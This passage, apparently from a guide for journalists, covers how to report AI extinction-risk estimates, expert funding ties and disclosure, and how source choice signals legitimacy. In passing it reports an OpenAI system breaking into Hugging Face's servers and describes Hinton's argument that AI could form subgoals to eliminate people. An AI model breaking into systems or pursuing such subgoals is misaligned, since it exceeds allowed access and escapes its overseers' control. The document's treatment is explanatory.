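Many estimates also depend on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. The developer of 15.ai, a text-to-speech site, put the risk of extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent because he expected that humanity would always find ways to intervene. Someone equally afraid of the technology, but with less faith in governments, might say 30 per cent. A reporter who quotes the low figure as a reason not to intervene has misunderstood it. *Taboo P(doom)* points out that "p(doom)" can also sound like the probability that disaster is inevitable,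 when most people mean the probability that it will happen.

Some people adjust their figures to account for other people's views. In June 2024 Hinton said his own impression was that the risk was above 50 per cent, but he gave 10 to 20 per cent after allowing for the views of people who disagreed with him. Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton. Averaging their figures would therefore count Hinton's opinion twice.

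### Do good forecasters know better?

If experts on AI aren't experts on forecasting, reporters could turn to superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine both skills in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

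After months of this, the groups still disagreed widely. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, about an eighth as high. Both groups were at least answering the same question, because the organisers had defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. One participant later said the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century.

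Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3 per cent chance of doing so by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern when he scored 18 months of more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecast was also too low. He predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

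These mistakes make the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk less reassuring, but only to the extent that those estimates relied on slow progress. A comment on another copy of King's essay suggests splitting p(doom) into the chance that someone builds AI as capable as people and the chance of disaster if they do. Suppose a superforecaster saw a 40 per cent chance of such AI this century and a 1 per cent chance that it would then cause extinction, for an overall risk of 0.4 per cent. If the superforecaster became certain that the AI would arrive, the estimate would rise only to 1 per cent, still below the experts' 3 per cent.

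Faster progress could also make disaster more likely once the AI exists, because people would have less time to make it safe. But someone's record of predicting AI's results on mathematics tests can't show how much more likely, or that company leaders, who predicted progress fairly well, are right about extinction. The risk of extinction also depends on whether alignment works and how governments react, as well as on how capable the models become. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's early questions, it found no clear link between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

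Harford describes another approach, a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters. It asks AI forecasters about disasters ranging from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. The smaller disasters may happen within a few years, so people can check those forecasts before deciding how far to rely on the figures for the larger ones.

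### Is it worth asking for a number?

A number is useful mainly because it can expose vague language. *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1 per cent to one person and below 20 per cent to another. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said in 2025 that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Readers could take this as reassurance or as a warning. In a September 2026 statement quoted by Semafor, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, but "meaningful" could describe 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

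Differences in p(doom) can also explain why people want different policies. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90 per cent and Ball put his below 0.1 per cent. Someone who agrees with Tegmark will accept expensive precautions that would look absurd to Ball. The explanation would be much the same if Tegmark's figure were 85 per cent.

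Small differences mean much less, but journalists and readers may still treat them as precise. A person who says 15 per cent isn't necessarily more worried than one who says 10. Lists of dozens of people's figures encourage this mistake and turn a disagreement about evidence into a ranking of people by how alarmed they are. King adds that "p(doom)" has become a badge for people worried about existential risk, some of whom give a high number to show that they belong. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* records that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose figure is above 95 per cent, has objected to the term.

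According to ifeng, Hinton uses his p(doom) figure only to show that the risk is serious. A reporter who prints it as a measurement therefore gives it a precision that Hinton disclaims.

A number can also replace the reasons behind it. Harford recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want. The forecast might have been accurate, but the company had not considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government told only that the risk is 10 per cent wouldn't know whether to prepare for engineered diseases or for AI agents that escape their developers' control.

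### Making the answer usable

A reporter who asks for a p(doom) should first find out what event the source has in mind, by what date, and whether the figure assumes that companies and governments carry on as they are. It also helps to ask whether the number is the source's own impression or allows for other people's opinions. Reporters should ask sceptics the same questions. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, has put the risk at zero, and a reporter could ask him whether he means this decade or ever.

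The reporter can then ask how the source arrived at the number. In 2023 Bengio explained part of his reasoning. He put the chance of AI reaching human level within a decade at 50 per cent, and the chance that the AI itself or people using it would then act against humanity on a large scale at more than 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives more than 25 per cent, so something else must have lowered his estimate to 20 per cent. A reporter could ask him what it was, and other researchers could dispute each step.

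Hinton's reasoning is easier to examine than his percentage. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's argument that an AI system given a goal may develop subgoals that make it want to get rid of people. A safety researcher could say whether current models do anything similar and how developers might detect it.

Some of the most useful answers contain no number. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who recently joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute, thinks he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) instead sorts the arguments into layers: the objections that occur to people first, the usual replies, and the replies to those. He admits that until recently his own case against worrying never got past the first layer. In January 2025, for example, he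 argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. A reporter could ask any source, worried or not, to state the best-known objection to their view and answer it.

Finally, the reporter should ask what would change the source's mind. Someone who says 10 per cent should be able to name a test result or an accident that would move the figure to 5 or 20. If nothing would move it, the reporter should tell readers that.

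Most of this fits into a sentence or two. A journalist could write that Hubinger "puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 at more than 10 per cent, mainly because he fears future systems that improve themselves, but has not explained how he reached that figure".

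## Which funding ties should be disclosed when an expert is quoted?

A reporter who quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate can name his employer, Anthropic, in the same sentence. Reporters usually mention employers. They more often miss shares, grants, and donations that reach an expert through a nonprofit. Many people who warn about AI work for organisations supported by a few rich donors, while many who oppose strict rules work for or invest in companies those rules would restrict. Some people have both kinds of tie.

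### Money behind the warnings

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is probably the largest funder of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Brownell reported in 2023 that it had supported the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. A story that quotes both Russell and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, therefore quotes two people whose organisations have shared a donor.

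The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has received large donations from Elon Musk and from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Politico put Buterin's 2021 gift at about $660 million. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, in which more than 50 organisations co-ordinate their policy work and develop campaign messages. If a reporter quotes two of the coalition's members, both may be repeating a message they worked out together.

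Some of these donors have money in AI companies too. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were early investors in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. It's hard to say which way such ties would bias anyone. A long industry-wide pause would probably cost Anthropic's investors money, but they might profit from rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals.

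The same is true of safety researchers at AI companies, who often receive part of their pay in shares. Warning about their employer's products could lower the value of those shares or, if such warnings work as marketing, raise it.

### Money behind the opposition

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It has $125 million, according to Futurism's *Pressing Matter*, and spends heavily against candidates who want to regulate AI. Obsolete, a newsletter very critical of the industry, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the PAC $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, is another major donor.

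OpenAI says it has given the super PAC Leading the Future no money and that Brockman donated in a personal capacity. But in June the director of Build American AI, the super PAC's sister nonprofit, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist. OpenAI denied it again. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

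A reporter who quotes Brockman on regulation should mention his $25 million donation to the super PAC. Mentioning it when quoting an OpenAI researcher who had no part in it would be unfair, especially since some of the company's staff have publicly distanced themselves from the PAC.

Build American AI has also paid people who look independent. Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired in May that a marketing agency working for it was offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Lorenz knew this because the agency had made her an offer.

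In April, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, received an email from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), the email gave the title of an article that supposedly hadn't been written yet, and offered only a written interview with loaded questions. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies, concluded that AI had probably written the email.

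Johnston's evidence of a link to Leading the Future was thin. Tom's Hardware explains that one public relations executive accounted for about half of the site's few shares on X, and that his firm's clients included a consulting company whose chief executive had co-founded the super PAC. Futurism called this "not a smoking gun". Leading the Future then said that an outside vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor. So there was a real connection, though the super PAC's leaders may not have known about it.

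University researchers can receive industry money too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer scientists at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. Some company money also goes to groups that support regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

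### How funding became a story

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, for AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention from present harms to distant catastrophes. That December he reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Fellows from both programmes usually appear in the news as unnamed "congressional aides", if at all, so readers can't look up who pays them. A reporter could write "an aide whose salary comes from a fellowship that AI companies help to fund" without identifying anyone.

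Brownell's "Doom, Inc.", which the Canadian business site The Logic published between Bordelon's two articles, made the broader claim that the warnings about extinction were part of "a coordinated and well-funded global effort" to convince lawmakers and the public. One piece of evidence was that Open Philanthropy had funded both the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Ramón Brena, the retired researcher who had signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, hadn't known this and thought the links deserved more scrutiny.

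Aguirre replied that the institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with the effective altruism movement. Yoshua Bengio told Brownell that he wasn't affiliated with either organisation and didn't consider himself an effective altruist. He said his work on the open letters was essential to protect democracy and humanity against AI's "immediate and potential threats". Geoffrey Hinton and Open Philanthropy did not respond.

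If Aguirre is right about the dates, the shared donor is poor evidence of co-ordination in 2023, because it last paid the institute about three years before the letters. Brownell had better evidence in the email to Brena, which showed that the institute was collecting signatures for the Center for AI Safety's statement. Aguirre didn't dispute that, and said the two groups shared a goal. Groups in most campaigns co-ordinate, including those for and against vaccines, so co-ordination is weak evidence of whether a cause is right.

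Brownell was less thorough about the other side. The main critic of the letters in her article was Richard Sutton, whom she called a pioneer of AI research. Although the article is about financial ties, it doesn't mention Keen Technologies, the start-up Sutton had joined two months earlier. The video game programmer John Carmack founded Keen to build artificial general intelligence, and a long pause in AI development could have been bad for such a company.

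### Who booked Coxon's interviews?

Jacob Coxon tried to address questions about his motives as soon as he resigned. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He had left before receiving any shares in the company, but he still owned shares in OpenAI.

On 24 September 2026 the technology and politics site Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm, had been booking interviews for Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. A user called SmokingJoe (2026) copied the site's summary to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. According to the summary, DEY. represents many prominent people in AI safety, and Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any third party. One source "who had direct knowledge" said that the firm had also booked Nate Soares, Eliezer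 Yudkowsky's co-author, in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

The summary names no sources, includes no reply from Coxon or DEY., and gives no date for Coxon's denial. He could have hired the firm afterwards, when he suddenly had more requests than one person could handle. If he was already working with it, the denial was false, which would hurt his credibility more than having a publicist. The claim about Soares bears on the timing because it suggests that the firm knew about the resignation before the public did.

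Pirate Wires argued that the public should know "who, exactly, is behind" the panic. A firm that books interviews isn't necessarily behind it, since companies, authors and universities all use publicists. Who paid the firm matters more. Readers lose little by not knowing if Coxon paid, but if an organisation campaigning for AI rules did, he was speaking with its help, and reporters should have said so.

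Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, goes further and describes Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who belonged to an organised movement before he joined either company, then chose when to go public with the movement's support. Goertzel also thinks Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt", and both could be true. Obsolete replies to such theories that no fake grassroots campaign can produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. That is a good argument that publicists didn't create the public's interest, but they may still have decided which programmes Coxon appeared on.

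The people questioning Coxon's ties have ties of their own. Ben Goertzel leads SingularityNET, which is trying to build general AI outside the big companies. Mike Solana, who founded Pirate Wires, has also been an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. These ties don't disprove the report about DEY. But a reporter who quotes either man on Coxon's motives should mention that man's ties, for the same reason that Coxon's shares are worth mentioning.

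### Does money buy opinions or follow them?

Donors give to people they already agree with, and companies hire people who want to build what they sell. We would therefore expect ties between experts and funders even if money had never changed anyone's opinion.

Dates can help separate the two explanations. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told Brownell that books about AI risk had persuaded him in 2015. He received his first grants from a fund linked to effective altruism in 2022, so the money can't have caused his original belief, though it could make the belief harder to give up. Sutton had also been working towards human-level AI for decades before he joined Keen.

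Funding can affect the news without changing anyone's mind. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell that "academics are always craving funding", and that its abundance had probably influenced which junior researchers entered the field and what they studied. Suppose that 100 researchers are evenly divided over whether AI could cause extinction. Donors pay 20 of the worried ones to study the question full time and talk to the press, while only five of the unworried ones have time for interviews. A reporter who calls everyone available will find that 80 per cent are worried. All 25 are sincere, and disclosing each person's grant wouldn't reveal that they don't represent the full 100. Company salaries can skew the pool the other way, for example when a reporter wants someone to explain how a new law would affect developers.

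### What happened in medicine

Medical reporters have dealt with this problem for much longer. Ray Moynihan and colleagues (2000) examined 207 American news stories about three drugs. Of the 170 that cited a study or an expert, half cited at least one with a financial tie to the drug's manufacturer. Only 39 per cent of those stories disclosed the tie, though the researchers had found all the ties in published scientific papers that reporters could also have checked.

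Eight years later, Michael Hochman and colleagues found that 42 per cent of 306 news articles about company-funded drug studies didn't mention the company funding. Yet 88 per cent of the newspaper editors they surveyed said their articles often or always reported such funding. Hardly any had a written policy requiring it. The Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics says the public deserves "as much information as possible to judge the reliability and motivations of sources", but it doesn't specify which ties reporters should disclose.

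Disclosing funding changes how people judge research, though not always sensibly. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the government had. The doctors marked down the company's trials even when the methods were rigorous. If doctors discount evidence they are trained to assess because of who funded it, newspaper readers may well do the same with a warning about AI.

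Disclosure can also make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the guesser knew about the incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this. A quoted expert has more reputation to lose than a stranger in an experiment, so the effect may be weaker in the news. But the experiment is a reason for reporters to keep checking a claim after disclosing the speaker's interest in it.

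None of these experiments tested news stories about AI, but they suggest that reporters should describe a funding tie specifically enough for readers to see how it bears on the expert's claim. They also suggest avoiding labels such as "industry-linked" or "billionaire-backed", which encourage distrust without explaining the tie.

### One rule for both sides

A workable rule would be to disclose any job, shareholding, grant or paid publicity that comes from an organisation with a stake in what the expert is saying, is worth at least $5,000 a year, and is current or ended within the past three years. Campaign groups count as having a stake because they want particular laws, and the expert's donations to them count as ties too. If one donor with a stake provides more than a quarter of the income of the expert's employer, the reporter should also name that donor. The disclosure should take no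 more than about 15 words and appear in the same sentence as the quote or the next one.

Some of these numbers come from existing disclosure rules. Many medical journals ask authors about ties from the previous three years, and American rules for government-funded health research use a $5,000 threshold. The threshold of a quarter of funding is a compromise, because a much lower share would require naming a donor for almost every university researcher, and a much higher one would miss nonprofits that could not survive without their main funder.

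Reporters should check ties again before they reuse an old quote. Matt Clifford, who had advised the British government on AI, was joining Anthropic by September 2026. Darling (2026) complains in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that British start-ups would now be competing against the man who was meant to be their champion. Reporters who reuse anything Clifford said about American AI companies before the move would need to update their description of him.

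The disclosure is often very short. Vinod Khosla had accused OpenAI's board members of following a "religion" of effective altruism, and Brownell introduced him as an "OpenAI investor". Three other quotes need slightly longer disclosures.

L'Allié told Brownell that the effective altruists he had met were mostly "well-meaning nerds". The year before, he had received grants of $87,000 and $17,000 from a fund that belongs to that movement, so the grants are directly relevant to his remark. Brownell reported them, along with L'Allié's explanation that they went to individuals and not to his organisation. In a shorter story, the reporter could write "L'Allié, who received $104,000 from an effective altruist fund last year".

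Sutton said of the case for existential risk, "I do not see an argument". A reporter quoting him could have added that he "recently joined a start-up that is trying to build general AI". Readers might then wonder whether he would welcome a pause in AI development, but they would still have to judge whether there is an argument for existential risk.

A reporter who quotes Coxon's complaint that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly needs to add only "who still owns shares in OpenAI", assuming the shares are worth more than $5,000. His accusation could have lowered their value, so this disclosure makes him slightly more credible. The report about DEY. isn't well enough established to include in the same sentence. Before the next interview, a reporter could ask Coxon who arranged it and who is paying them, and print the answer.

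## How does the choice of voices signal whether a concern is legitimate?

How reporters use a source can suggest to readers whether a view is worth debating. A reporter can present the same sentence about extinction as a scientist's warning, with a colleague's response, or as a strange thing somebody said.

### Hallin's three spheres

The media scholar Daniel Hallin described this sorting in *The Uncensored War* (1986), a study of American coverage of Vietnam. *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009), by the journalism professor Jay Rosen on PressThink, compares Hallin's diagram to a doughnut. The hole is the sphere of consensus, the ring is the sphere of legitimate controversy, and everything outside is the sphere of deviance.

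Hallin wrote that on matters of consensus, journalists "do not feel compelled either to present opposing views" or to stay neutral. They quote no opponent because they can't imagine a reasonable one. In AI news, reporters say that OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face's servers, and they don't look for someone to deny it.

The sphere of legitimate controversy covers elections, bills and other disputes that established politicians recognise. Reporters quote both sides and keep their own opinions out. The sphere of deviance contains views that journalists and the political mainstream consider "unworthy of being heard". Reporters either leave these views out or treat the people who hold them as curiosities. Hallin's example was a rule that required American broadcasters to air opposing views on public issues but didn't oblige them to give Communists any time.

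The spheres describe what journalists treat as arguable, which may be a poor guide to what is true. Rosen thinks American political reporters wrongly treated the case for invading Iraq as a matter of consensus. He argues that journalists seldom notice they are making such choices, so they can't explain them. The boundaries also move, for example when a presidential candidate starts talking about an issue that reporters had ignored.

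### Where reporters have placed AI extinction

Before 2023, how journalists treated the idea that AI could cause human extinction depended heavily on who raised it. On 2 December 2014 the BBC reported Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. It also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was more hopeful, so the story was sourced as reporters source a legitimate controversy. But the idea had still not caught on with the public by December 2022, when the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for awareness of such risks, asked people to name three likely causes of human extinction and only about 7 per cent mentioned AI.

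At a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about AI twice within a few minutes. He first asked about the pause letter, which he attributed to a thousand of "the world's smartest people". Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, answered directly about the administration's plans. Doocy then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, and Jean-Pierre thanked him for the drama.

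Some of the coverage was about the laughter. Asher (2023) reported the exchange for the Independent in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, and the headline of Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* also mentioned a "Robot Apocalypse". This is how reporters treat a deviant view. Yudkowsky's lower standing is not the only explanation, though, because his claim was also much more extreme than the letter's and Doocy had phrased the question as a joke.

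Two months later, hundreds of scientists and executives signed the extinction statement, and someone asked Jean-Pierre about that too. She wouldn't say whether President Biden believed that AI could lead to extinction, but she called it one of the most powerful technologies of our time and said the administration took the risks seriously. The account of her answer, from a newsletter that an anonymous blog reposted as *AI will kill us all* (2023), doesn't mention any laughter.

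News stories now treated extinction as a legitimate controversy. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, for example, set more than 350 signatories against critics who pointed to stolen data, exploited workers and energy use. But some journalists still wrote about worried people as if they belonged to a sect. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) complained about a Washington Post article from that summer, which called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk" from "the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. Price is a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has reason to want the subject taken seriously.

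By September 2026, some stories cited no sceptics. One, published by Axios on the 9th, cited Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano on the danger. Its choice of sources alone suggests near-consensus about the danger, but the story also reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as a public relations blunder or as marketing before Anthropic's share sale.

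Other journalists were unconvinced. Ten days later the Irish Times published Mark O'Connell's column *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026). According to its summary, apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". Three days after that, in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers". So extinction was still a legitimate controversy, but reporters no longer always felt they needed someone to dispute it.

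Reporters also had less control over which concerns counted as legitimate than they did in Hallin's day. PressThink argued in 2009 that the internet would weaken the press's power to decide what counts as a reasonable debate, because readers could now find each other. Coxon's posts had a very large audience on X before most newspapers had written about him.

### Twenty-two words and a list of names

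The warning came from different people in the extinction statement, which says that the world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, as it should with other large threats like nuclear war and pandemics. The statement gives no reasons and proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it, but readers can judge it only by who signed.

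Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the first signatories listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed by Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Amodei. The page labels each signatory an "AI scientist" or a "notable figure". It lists Hassabis and Amodei as scientists, although both run companies, and Altman as a notable figure, along with Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

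The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) used credentials to show journalists why the statement's signatories mattered. It listed three Turing Award winners, the two most cited computer scientists, and the writers of standard textbooks. One of the prizewinners, Martin Hellman, won for his work on cryptography. The release also mentioned that no leaders from Meta had signed.

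The press release also claimed more than the signatories had. Its headline said that top scientists put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", but they had agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war. Someone who thought nuclear war was ten times more likely than extinction from AI could have signed. The release then said the coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, though a list of signatures can show only that the signatories think it is one.

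### A campaign, or existing opinion made visible?

The organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to "open up discussion". They also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that worried experts would know about each other and know that the others knew too. Without it, privately worried researchers may all keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, each thinking that nobody else is worried.

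Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian campaign group, described something like this to Brownell later that year. He said the open letters had played a huge role in changing the conversation, and that it was gratifying "to know that we weren't crazy".

Critics saw an attempt to manipulate public opinion. In an email to Ramón Brena, the retired researcher in Mexico, the Future of Life Institute said it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks". Brena thought the comparison with pandemics was manipulative so soon after Covid, and felt that "something was off". Richard Sutton called the open letters a deliberate effort to shift the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. Noema objected to steering public discussion towards hypothetical risks when there were real problems to debate. *Talking existential risk into being*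 (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) describes the growing influence of the extinction argument as part of AI hype.

Both accounts can be true, because making an opinion visible can make it acceptable. The email leaves little doubt that the organisers meant to change what people could say, but they didn't invent the opinion. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, an earlier survey by Katja Grace's group found that the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent.

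The list of people who signed the extinction statement is a poor guide to how common the opinion was, because a reporter can't tell from it how many would have refused. Sutton, for example, wasn't asked to sign, and supposed that this was because his answer to the pause letter had been so clear.

The think tank Rethink Priorities found that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement. When it asked those who disagreed why, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many others said that different threats were more urgent. Officials also came to accept the concern. After a summit on AI safety in Britain that November, Canada's innovation minister told Brownell that "everyone acknowledged" a potential existential risk.

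In 2026 some safety groups turned to video creators instead of prizewinning scientists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley where creators who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on how to warn their followers about rogue AI. A Turing Award may impress an editor, but people may trust a book reviewer they have followed for years more than a prizewinner they don't know.

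### Do readers care who is speaking?

The psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students articles on topics such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students read that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, a net 23 per cent of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, against about 7 per cent when they didn't. After four weeks the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students no longer connected what they had read with its source.

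No one seems to have run the equivalent experiment on AI extinction, attributing the same warning to different people. The closest are two studies by the Existential Risk Observatory, which asked people about extinction before and after they read an article or watched a video. The first surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people, 50 for each item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

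Readers of the study noticed that a CNN clip featuring Hawking had worked especially well. One suggested this was because people saw him as a genius and he wasn't politically divisive. Another credited James Barrat, a writer who also appears in the clip and speaks very well. The study can't show which was right, because nobody saw the clip without Hawking.

The second study, in April 2023, tested seven media items on 350 Americans. After reading an article in the Economist, 52 per cent of participants ranked AI higher among the causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. The figure was 48 per cent for Yudkowsky's essay in Time and about 30 per cent for each of two items from Fox News. More than 80 per cent of participants trusted the Economist and Time to some degree, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox. From this, the Existential Risk Observatory concluded that reputable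 outlets are more persuasive.

That conclusion is shaky because, with 50 people per item, the gap between Yudkowsky's essay and Fox is only about nine people, which could be chance. The items also differed in length, format and argument. The Fox video raised people's average estimate of the risk by about 8 points, as much as the Economist did. Time also published an article by Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer science professor. It raised the average by only about 4 points, while the essay by Yudkowsky, who has no degree, raised it by 11. Readers trusted Time equally in both cases, so they evidently responded to something else.

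Both studies have other weaknesses. They had no control group, and people who have just read about AI and extinction can guess what answers the researchers want. The awareness measure counted everyone who moved AI up the list but treated those who moved it down as unaffected, so even random changes would have looked like success. A reader warned that the company supplying the participants has an unusually liberal and educated pool, 74 per cent of whom had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

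Polls suggest that mentioning a proposal's supporters makes little difference to public opinion. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about a pause in AI research. One version of the question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for it. Depending on the version, 58 to 61 per cent were in favour. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 adults a similar question, but said only that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and found 51 per cent in favour. The wording about leaders may not explain the lower figure, because these were separate polls, and one of YouGov's versions also mentioned opposition and still found 60 per cent in favour.

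Two randomised experiments from 2025 found that the speaker made almost no difference, though neither concerned extinction. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, the bad news lowered people's opinion of that effect by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a news outlet. The speaker clearly affected only one of the many things measured, whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. But the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions were backed by science.

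In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) told some of 1,601 Americans that a policy expert had written a message and told others that an AI had written it. The messages were about equally persuasive either way.

These results are compatible with the submarine experiment, because Oppenheimer and Pravda differed much more in credibility to Americans than a scientist and a newspaper do. Perhaps most readers accept any source that seems respectable and discount only the ones they distrust. If so, a warning would be only slightly more persuasive from a Nobel laureate than from a professor, but could be much less persuasive from someone readers distrust.

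Focus groups in the summer of 2026 fit that guess. The research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show how they felt. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. The liberals found these fairly convincing, but the conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

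However, Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. It was also looking for a message that would build support for safety rules. The result is still a useful hint that an event can persuade people who are unmoved by a famous name.

People who know little about a subject may be the easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a March 2026 Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those new to the topic, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. No self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 per cent lowered them,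 though the group was so small that this may be only one or two people. The audience had chosen to attend, and everyone heard the same speakers, so the survey can't separate the effect of the speakers from that of their arguments.

### When the name does the arguing

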